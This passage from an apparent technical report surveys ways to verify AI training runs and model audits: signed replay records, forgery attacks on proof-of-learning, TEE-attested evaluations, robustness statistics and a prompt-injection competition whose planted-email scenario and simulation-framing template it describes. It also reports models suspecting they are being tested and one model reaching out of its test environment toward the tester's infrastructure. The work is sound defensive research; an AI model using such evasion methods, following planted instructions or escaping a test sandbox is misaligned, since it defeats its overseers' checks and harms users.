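PAL*M's training records depend on trust in a chipmaker's hardware. Another way to check a training run is to repeat some of it and compare the results. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every step of a run in a signed chain and replays a random sample of the steps. Liu and Sharma built it for machine-learning research, where one conference received 60,000 submissions in a year and reviewers don't have the resources to repeat the training behind them. A regulator or a customer could use the same kind of record to check a commercial model.

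Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of data, calculates how the weights should change to predict that batch better, and adjusts them. It usually keeps an optimiser state, mainly running averages of earlier adjustments, which influence the next one. The same weights, optimiser state, batch and program should give the same result every time, so a checker can replay one step without repeating the others.

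### One record in the chain

A program called the prover runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machine. For each step, it builds a record in this order:

1. It stores fingerprints of the current weights, the optimiser state and the data batch.
2. The training program carries out the update, and the prover stores fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The prover hashes all of this with the previous record and a nonce for the run, and converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at or below a threshold, 0.01 in the main tests, it checks the step.
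4. To check a step, it restores the old weights and optimiser state and runs the declared update rule again. It compares the whole optimiser state, the fingerprint of the weights, and the exact value of one randomly chosen weight.
5. If the trainer wants to release the model at this point, the prover adds a hash of all the weights and a few sampled values.

The trainer commits to the result in step 2 before learning in step 3 whether the prover will check it. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, and the prover signs each record with a key it uses only once. The fingerprints at the end of one training step must match those at the start of the next, which stops the trainer from swapping the weights between training steps.

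The update rule is a compiled program that includes the model's design and the training method. The trainer commits to the program's hash in advance and can keep the program private. The system measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain hidden training data.

Signed training records are older than this system. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) put the data, settings and weights into a signed hash tree so that a verifier could check all or part of a run. Liu and Sharma's main addition is a fingerprint that takes so little compute that it can be calculated at every step.

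### A fingerprint that makes small changes visible

The prover multiplies each row of weights by fixed random numbers, adds up the products, and hashes the sums. It keeps far fewer sums than there are weights. In a toy example with a row of four weights (5, 2, 7 and 1), the prover multiplies the weights by 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first sum, and by 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the second.

| Weights | First sum | Second sum |
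|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 7, 1 (original) | 34 | 92 |
| 6, 2, 7, 1 (one changed) | 35 | 93 |
| 7, 1, 7, 1 (two changed) | 34 | 90 |
| 8, −1, 8, 1 (three changed) | 34 | 92 |

To leave both sums the same, a cheater has to alter at least three weights in the row, by amounts in exactly the right proportion. In general, a hidden change to a row with m sums must alter at least m + 1 weights. The more weights a trainer has to change to escape the fingerprint, the more likely the exact check of a random weight is to find one of them.

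### The sampling arithmetic

If the prover replays each step with probability p and k steps are false, the chance of checking at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps | Chance at p = 1% | Chance at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so a trainer who falsifies 500 steps is almost certain to be caught whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. But a trainer who falsifies only one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and that step is enough to replace the entire model with one trained in secret.

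A limit on the size of each update would help detect a replaced model. Replacing the model in one step would exceed the limit, and spreading the replacement over hundreds of smaller steps would give the sampling more chances to catch it. The fingerprints don't show how far the weights moved, so the prover would have to record that separately. The prover can already store the model's highest-scoring outputs for each batch, and a sudden replacement would probably be visible in them.

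A cheater could also repeat the training run until it passes the check. The formula implies that a trainer with 100 false steps would escape a 1% check in more than a third of runs. Liu and Sharma estimate that a cheater would need about 100 full runs, but that is the average number of runs before the prover checks one particular step. Their rule that each nonce allows only one attempt, and that an abandoned run counts as a failure, is therefore essential. A verifier should also publish failed attempts, or a trainer could keep asking for new nonces.

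### The paper's own bound is weaker

The simple formula assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. The prover compares only one weight exactly, however, and the trainer can see the numbers behind the fingerprint and design a change that leaves it the same. For changes to the weights, Liu and Sharma therefore prove only that

chance of missing a false step ≤ 1 − p × G / N

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that the hidden change must have altered. (They add a negligible term for the chance of breaking the cryptography.)

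Suppose a model has 2.02 billion weights in rows of 2,048, and the fingerprint keeps 21 sums per row. A change to one row must alter at least 22 weights to stay hidden from the fingerprint. If it alters exactly 22, the prover's exact check has about a 1 in 92 million chance of landing on an altered weight, even when the prover replays that step. If the trainer alters 22 weights in every row, the chance rises to about 1%. With a replay chance of p = 1% per step and 500 false steps, the guaranteed chance of detection is still only about 5%, compared with over 99% under the simple formula.

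An ordinary false step, such as training on an undeclared batch, changes nearly all the weights and the fingerprint, so the simple formula describes it well. The bound matters when a trainer can design a useful change that doesn't alter the fingerprint. A standard could close most of this gap by requiring the replay to compare every weight. This should add little work, because the replay already calculates them all.

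### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the data tests, they secretly added, removed or replaced training sequences while the prover checked 1% of the steps. The checks caught almost every attack large enough to count as effective poisoning in earlier research, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. But they spread each attack evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. An attacker could instead put all the poisoned text into a few batches, although it is less clear that the model would retain what it learned from them until the end of training.

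They also tried to defeat the fingerprint directly. Starting from an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters, they used a standard training algorithm to try to change its answers to chosen text while keeping its other answers and its fingerprint the same. In one version, they allowed only changes that should be invisible to the fingerprint. The fingerprint still differed by more than the permitted rounding error in every case they plotted. This is encouraging, but a dedicated attacker might find a better method.

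In the largest run, a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, training with the system took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. At that rate, a 30-day run would take up to 5.7 days longer. Most of the delay comes from writing the record and copying the optimiser state to ordinary memory in case the prover checks the step. The time and memory measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, a tiny part of a full run.

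### Why earlier replay schemes failed

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the data used in between. A verifier repeats some of the intervals and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. The verifier can't expect an exact match, because GPUs often round and add numbers in slightly different ways. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

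*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described forgeries that took less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that those forgeries worked only under certain settings, but presented two attacks that were more reliable and took less computation.

The first attack exploits the tolerance for rounding differences. A thief takes a stolen model, invents starting weights and fills the log with small, equal steps from those weights to the stolen ones. Suppose one weight has to move from 0 to 1 and the verifier tolerates differences of 0.01. The thief logs 1,000 steps of 0.001 and declares a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays a step, the weight hardly moves, so the result differs from the log by only about 0.001. Every step passes, although the thief did no training. In tests on image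 classifiers, the forged log passed even when the verifier replayed all of it.

The second attack exploits how the verifier chooses which steps to replay. To save work, the verifier replayed only the largest updates, on the theory that forged logs contain big jumps. The attacker made five large, genuine updates in each pass through the data and invented the rest. The verifier checked the five genuine ones and accepted the log.

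Training Witnesses limits the first attack by replaying steps on the same machine, where the results should match almost exactly. It avoids the second by choosing those steps at random after the trainer has committed to them. A person still needs to check the declared settings, because a log can accurately record steps with a learning rate so close to zero that they barely change the model.

### Replay by an outside auditor

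An auditor who replays steps on different hardware has to deal with rounding differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate at higher precision, round the results and share some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. This gave identical results across three types of NVIDIA GPU, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters.

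*OPEN-1B* (2026) went further with a public language model. Anyone can rerun any step of its main training on an ordinary PC or Mac and get the same result to the last bit. This made the main calculations several times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, the model trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model that used 4 trillion tokens, and scored lower on standard tests.

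For private fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lets a client or its auditor do the replaying. The provider seals its records and saved states before the auditor draws the sample. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public source that neither side controls, though the prototype generated them locally. The team reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These runs trained only a small adapter, which is much less work than training all the weights.

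ReplayAudit also directs more of its checks to steps with unusual reported values. In one set of tests, these steps included 9 of 15 with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 with a skipped update. In timing tests on a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate fraud compared with purely random sampling, but took 38% longer when skipped updates were not among the unusual steps. The trainer supplies the values that guide this targeting, so it should only supplement random sampling, as Fang and colleagues' second attack shows.

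### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The auditor in ReplayAudit sees the model and the training data, which many companies would refuse to show. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The proof doesn't require trusted hardware or software on the trainer's machine.

The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs of training is how long they take to generate. *zkDL* (2023) proved each training update in less than a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a mid-sized image model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, reports that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step of adapter fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion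 parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days.

A trainer could save time by proving only a random sample of steps, but proving even 1% of them would take about ten times as much work as the training. It takes less work to prove only how the finished model scores on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor chooses the test text after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not show what data the model learned from.

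Most of these systems also prove a simplified, whole-number version of the calculation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a proof of training should cover the arithmetic the GPU actually performed. In their design, the trainer would commit to intermediate results during the run and later prove random samples of them. They estimate that the design would slow the largest training runs by 2% to 10% and that a working prototype would take about 36 months to build. They have not built the system and list 13 open problems.

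### Statistical tests and searches for training data

A model's behaviour offers some evidence of its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. A verifier with the saved checkpoints can test whether each one shows this improvement on the data that the log lists just before it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training and can reveal invented checkpoints or skipped data.

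The test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Choi and colleagues could sometimes find additions by retraining the segments in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount. But they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet rule out copyright violations or backdoors.

Outsiders without the training log have an even harder task. In lawsuits, people sometimes offer a model's familiarity with a text as proof that the developer used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, object that nobody can calculate how often such a test gives a false alarm, because that would require comparable models known not to have been trained on the text. They recommend planting special text in advance, watermarking the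 data, or getting the model to reproduce the disputed text. For example, an author could choose one of 1,000 random phrases and publish only that one. If a test later ranks that phrase as the most familiar of the 1,000 to a model, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

Training Witnesses replaces these guesses with a search. Its record contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch. To check whether a test question was in the data, a verifier hashes the question the same way and looks for a match. If the record is accurate and there is no match, the question was not in the data word for word. A paraphrase would have different hashes, so the search can't rule out that the model saw the question in other words.

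The hashes may also reveal more than they should. Neighbouring runs overlap, and the prover uses a fast hash with a simple pattern:

next hash = a × this hash − a^L × token that leaves + token that enters

Here a is a fixed number, and the calculation keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Anyone who has two neighbouring hashes, a and the prime would therefore have only two unknown tokens to find. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a computer can try the possible combinations. Unless the software adds further protection, a hospital should not publish such a record for a model trained on patients' notes.

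### Software that guards itself, and much larger models

The practical version of Training Witnesses depends on obfuscated software, which is deliberately made hard to understand or modify. The software holds the signing keys, checks that nobody has tampered with the rest of the prover, and helps keep the choice of steps unpredictable. It runs on the machine of the trainer being checked. If the trainer extracted the keys, they could sign a false record, just as the TEE.fail researchers signed false quotes.

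Liu and Sharma acknowledge this. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they gave the packaged software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a record. The agent tried for eight hours and failed. This is a weak test because a company with a valuable secret could spend months on the problem and use many agents.

The formal analysis allows a proof system to replace the obfuscated program. Protected hardware could also replace it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a TEE recompute only the parts of a run that the client selects, so the main training can stay on ordinary GPUs. This is a better choice than obfuscation when the trainer has a strong reason to cheat, although it again requires trusting a chipmaker. For research papers, where the usual problem is careless or exaggerated reporting, the obfuscated version may be enough.

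The other open question is scale. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving its weights after every step would take about 810 gigabytes each time. They also estimate that one common way of dividing a model among GPUs loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when the results must be exactly repeatable. Liu and Sharma found that overhead rose steadily with model size, but they used at most two GPUs, so they did not test whether replay would remain exact or practical across thousands.

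On a large cluster, an auditor could also gather evidence independently of the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose placing an auditor's device on the network between the machines to record hashes of their traffic. The trainer could not then invent a run, because the invented steps would have to match the recorded traffic.

### What a provenance standard should check

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists four kinds of cheating that a proof should rule out: using data outside the approved set, skipping or reordering updates, changing the settings, and exceeding quotas on the data. A standard also has to cover the beginning and end of the run.

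| Item | What Training Witnesses provides | What a standard should add |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A hash, and a copy for the verifier | A training record for any earlier model, or a random start that the trainer could not choose |
| Update rule | A hash of the program and a check of its size | Review of the program and settings by an assessor |
| Every update | A signed chain with random replays | Comparison of all weights, a limit on update size, and a public count of failed attempts |
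| Data included | Hashes of each batch | Protection for private text |
| Data excluded | A search for exact matches | A search for close copies |
| Released weights | A match with a recorded checkpoint | A record of any later compression or fine-tuning |

In Choi and colleagues' method, the trainer calculates the random seed from a hash of the dataset, and the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data changes both, so a trainer can't easily find a false dataset that leads to the same model.

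To check the released weights, the verifier calculates the published model's fingerprint, looks for it in the chain, then checks the full hash and the sampled values. Companies often compress a model before release, and the compressed file would fail this check. The standard should therefore require a separate record for each later change, as PAL*M does for compression and fine-tuning done inside protected hardware. Otherwise, a company could publish an accurate record for one model and sell a different one.

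## Attestable Audits and what a stress test must show

A hospital cannot determine how a finished model will behave from its training record, even a complete one. Somebody has to test the model, and the hospital has to know that the published score belongs to the model it is buying. The developer risks a leak by giving the auditor the weights, and if the auditor shares the test questions, it cannot rule out that the developer trained the model on them.

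*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE that receives the weights and the questions in encrypted form and publishes only the result. PAL*M can also attest an evaluation, among other operations, but *Attestable Audits* deals more fully with the case where a developer and an auditor distrust each other.

### How a score gets tied to a model

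The audit works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of a program and a set of questions.
2. The TEE starts from a published image and, as in WCM, signs evidence that contains a temporary public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this evidence, then encrypt the weights and the test for the TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
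5. The TEE sends one overall score to a public log, together with signed evidence.

The evidence has to cover three things:

signed evidence = signature over (hash of weights, hash of test, score)

Schnabl and colleagues describe it this way, but their pseudocode for this step signs only the two hashes. If software followed the pseudocode literally, the untrusted host could replace the score on its way to the log, and the signature would still be valid. Anyone who builds the system should first check that the signature covers the score.

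The score helps the hospital only if the audited model is the one that answers its prompts. The TEE that later serves the model fetches the audit evidence, hashes the weights it received and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the evidence. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. If the model gives dangerous advice, the hospital can show the regulator that statement as proof that the audit missed something.

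Publishing a single score also protects the weights, because a dishonest auditor's program can leak little information about them through its result. Each user session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory, so one user's prompts can't leak to the next. But a user can still try to reconstruct parts of a model from its answers, and Schnabl and colleagues don't solve that problem. Outsiders see only a hash of the test, so they have to trust the regulator that the questions were hard enough.

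### The prototype's results and cost

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. The tests used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that might draw a toxic reply). For comparison, the team also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

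| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches the 4-core machine without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

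Most of that overhead comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce it to about five times, which now looks too pessimistic. When the PAL*M team ran an uncompressed version of the same model on a protected H100, attestation made MMLU take 12.6% longer. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid attested testing of a model that fits on one GPU.

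Compression is a more lasting problem. The protocol lets a developer audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, with evidence that the compressed version came from the full one. This evidence doesn't show that the two behave alike, and in the prototype their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points. A dishonest developer could try to train a model that behaves well only after compression. The audit should cover the weights that customers will use.

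The choice of hardware also limits what the prototype proves. Amazon makes the Nitro system and runs the cloud, so anyone who distrusts Amazon gains little from its signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' TEEs and letting each reader choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because an attacker can read them by breaking any one of the TEEs. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access. TEE.fail undermined that assumption for Intel and AMD servers a few months later.

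### Three ways to measure robustness

The prototype's benchmarks mostly measure performance under ordinary conditions. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts were attempts to get around a model's safety training. A stress test has to measure what happens when inputs are damaged, hostile or unfamiliar.

*Accuracy under perturbation* is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly after a small change that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error in a patient's note. The result depends heavily on whether the tester reports the average or the worst case. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 notes correctly, and the tester then makes ten altered versions of each note. If the model classifies nine of the ten versions correctly for each of those 90 notes, and none for the other ten notes, its average accuracy is 81%. But its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker who chooses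 the version can make it fail on every note.

*Attack success rate* is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Readers can learn little from it without a description of the attackers and a definition of an attempt.

*Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs* covers cases unlike the training data, such as a child's record sent to a model trained on adults. For these cases, a tester should count how often the model is right, is wrong or declines to answer. A model that answers 60 cases correctly and passes the other 40 to a doctor is safer than one that gets 70 right and 30 wrong, although the second has higher accuracy.

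A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so certifying it only as "robust" is close to useless. Faults in the memory that holds the weights need a separate test, as GPUHammer showed.

### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is most useful for perturbation tests. It provides methods but no pass mark, which users must set themselves. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a stated range rather than testing a sample. For example, a tester might prove that a small network gives the same diagnosis for a scan at any brightness within 10% of the original. Such proofs are much harder to apply to a language model's free text, partly because nobody has an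 exact definition of "the same answer." A third part, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025.

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It contains no conformance requirements, but it is useful for a standard because it lets an assessor describe a threat precisely, such as an attacker who can't see the model's instructions but controls one web page the model reads.

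ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. It requires developers to test models and systems for security before release, and operators to test them before deployment. It also recommends using independent testers. The next section covers the rest of the standard.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It leaves the technical detail to standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting at the start of 2026. A separate EU Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, the code calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and safety margins for uncertainty in the results.

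None of these documents specifies how many attacks a test of a language model must include or what score counts as a pass. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same document and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a laboratory sends the hospital's model 1,000 requests and finds no dangerous answer. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

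(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would produce at least one dangerous answer in more than 95% of such tests, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. If a test has a different number of trials and no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 0.3% may still be too high. A hospital that sends 10,000 requests a day could get up to 30 dangerous answers daily from a model that passed.

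Requiring a perfect run also fails many good models. The table compares three rules that each give a model with a 0.3% failure rate about a 5% chance of passing.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,580 | 1 | 53% |
| 2,600 | 3 | 74% |

A test with more trials and a few permitted failures is fairer to developers and no easier for bad models to pass. But, as with Training Witnesses, failed attempts have to be public, because a model with a 0.3% failure rate that takes the first test 20 times, with new questions each time, has about a 64% chance of passing at least once. *Attestable Audits* makes it possible to log every audit that started, because the TEE publishes its first evidence before it receives the model.

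The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. A bound calculated from adult patients' requests doesn't apply to children, and last year's requests may not represent next year's.

An attacker breaks the assumption. Suppose one phrase always makes the model reveal patient records, and it appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. A random test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, but anyone who discovers the phrase can use it in every request. The laboratory's 0.3% bound would still be correct for ordinary users, but it would not apply to the attacker's requests.

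### When people search for failures

The best recent evidence on deliberate attacks comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers sponsored it, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis method. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

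Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent messages. A planted marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

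The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The results for the most and least resistant models show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
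| Success of 2,679 saved attacks in a later rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the first model resists 99.5% of attacks, and a critic could truthfully say that attackers beat it in more than a third of the scenarios. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Across all models, successful attacks made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

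The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. In practice the chance varies by scenario, since Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of them. Still, an attack success rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many attempts an attacker can make.

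Skill mattered as well as numbers. One participant wrote a template that told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A laboratory that had not hired this person might have reported much better results. Attacks that beat strong models also worked best on other models. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test should therefore begin with attacks that have beaten the strongest models available and then let people adapt them.

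Attackers in the competition had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would first have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. The bound doesn't apply to attacks made over several turns or with months to prepare. Several sponsors also had models in the competition and staff who co-wrote the paper, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

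CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defences. A fixed list of attacks is useful for catching old mistakes, but a model that passes may have learned to resist only the attacks on that list.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A certificate based on such a test describes how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, but the hospital needs to know how it behaves the rest of the time. Attestation can't supply that information, because the weights have the same hash in both situations.

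It is harder to say how much the suspicion matters. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness of a test from a change in behaviour because of it. Anthropic's own audit found that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice the model made, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of that influence.

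In an experiment at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. So a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself make its score worthless. But a score that depends on what the model guesses the test is for is a poor basis for a certificate.

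A standard should require the laboratory to measure this dependence, for example by running matched cases with different descriptions of their purpose and reporting the difference in results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also tests directly whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. As a third check, a TEE could replay the hospital's real requests to the model, with patients' permission, and publish only the failure rate, so the auditor would never see the records.

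### What a behavioural standard has to fix

The developer, the laboratory and the regulator should agree on the entries below before the test begins. The numbers are examples for the hospital's model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the exact file the hospital will run, after any compression |
| Surrounding system | Hashes of the system prompt, filters and serving software, plus a list of tools and settings |
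| Ordinary requests | 2,600 drawn at random from recent use, with at most three dangerous answers |
| Attackers | Ten testers with 100 hours each, who see whole conversations but not the weights |
| Pass mark for attacks | No patient record revealed, and no more than two of 40 other scenarios broken |
| Secrecy | New questions for every audit, known only to the auditor and the regulator |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier after a listed event |

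The certificate should cover the system around the model because that system changes the results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their saved attacks on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded with the model's reasoning switched off and 30% with it on. Most models in the competition ran with reasoning off, so their scores may not apply to customers who leave it on. Tools matter even more, because a model that could otherwise only write text can send a patient's record to a stranger once it is connected to an email account.

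The attackers' budget should grow with the harm a failure could cause. It should cover computing power as well as people, because automated tools can make far more attempts than a human tester. A laboratory should also report every attempt, including abandoned ones, because leaving them out changes the success rate as much as it did in the competition.

A test is hard to keep secret after its first use. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks but gave each developer the data on its own models. That is the right way to get weaknesses fixed, but it means the same attacks can't fairly test those developers' next models. The laboratory also has to keep the answers from the model. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security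 alert. A TEE with no network connection would block that route. However, a test of an agent that browses the web needs some connection, which the laboratory would have to simulate.

Any change to the weights, system prompt, filters or tools should require a new test, because results don't carry over from one version to the next, even when the model improves. Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16% of the saved attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a developer can't assume that the next update will also lower the failure rate. To keep costs down, the standard could allow a shorter test for small changes if the laboratory decides what counts as small.

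Hashes can enforce part of this rule. A TEE that follows the *Attestable Audits* protocol serves a model only if its weights match the audited ones. But the check in the protocol's pseudocode doesn't cover the system prompt or the list of tools, so a standard would have to add them.

A newly discovered attack that works on a similar model should also trigger a retest, as should a serious failure in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring after deployment, and a certificate needs the same kind of follow-up. A new attack or a failure in use doesn't change any hashes, so the signed evidence would remain valid after the certificate should have lapsed. The regulator therefore needs a way to withdraw a score from the log, and the serving TEE has to check for withdrawals while it runs.

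## The SL5 standard and the NIST and ETSI documents

Buyers need a text that defines protected hardware before they can require it, and laboratories need the same text before they can test products. Four documents from 2026 come closest to providing one for AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI developer could withstand attacks by the most capable states. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) sets a baseline for ordinary data centres that run AI. The other two are NIST drafts. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) look for gaps in the security of AI data centres in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and Bartock and colleagues present the prototype that releases a model's key to an attested machine.

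| Document | Status | Intended reader | Means of testing conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Preliminary draft, version 0.1, March 2026 | Leading AI developers | Acceptance tests on a sample of AI chips; no procedures for the rest |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published specification, version 1.1.1, May 2026 | Designers of AI computing platforms | A form for suppliers to complete, copied from a standard for consumer devices |
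| NIST SP 800-239 | Initial public draft, July 2026, open for comment until 25 September | Organisations that build or run AI data centres | None |
| NIST IR 8320E | Initial public draft, May 2026, open for comment until 13 July | Security staff, administrators and developers | A script that demonstrates one successful key release |

Only ETSI has published a finished specification, and all four documents are voluntary for private companies.

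### The attackers behind each security level

SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated how feasible each one was. They then defined each level by the attackers a developer at that level should be able to stop.

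| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
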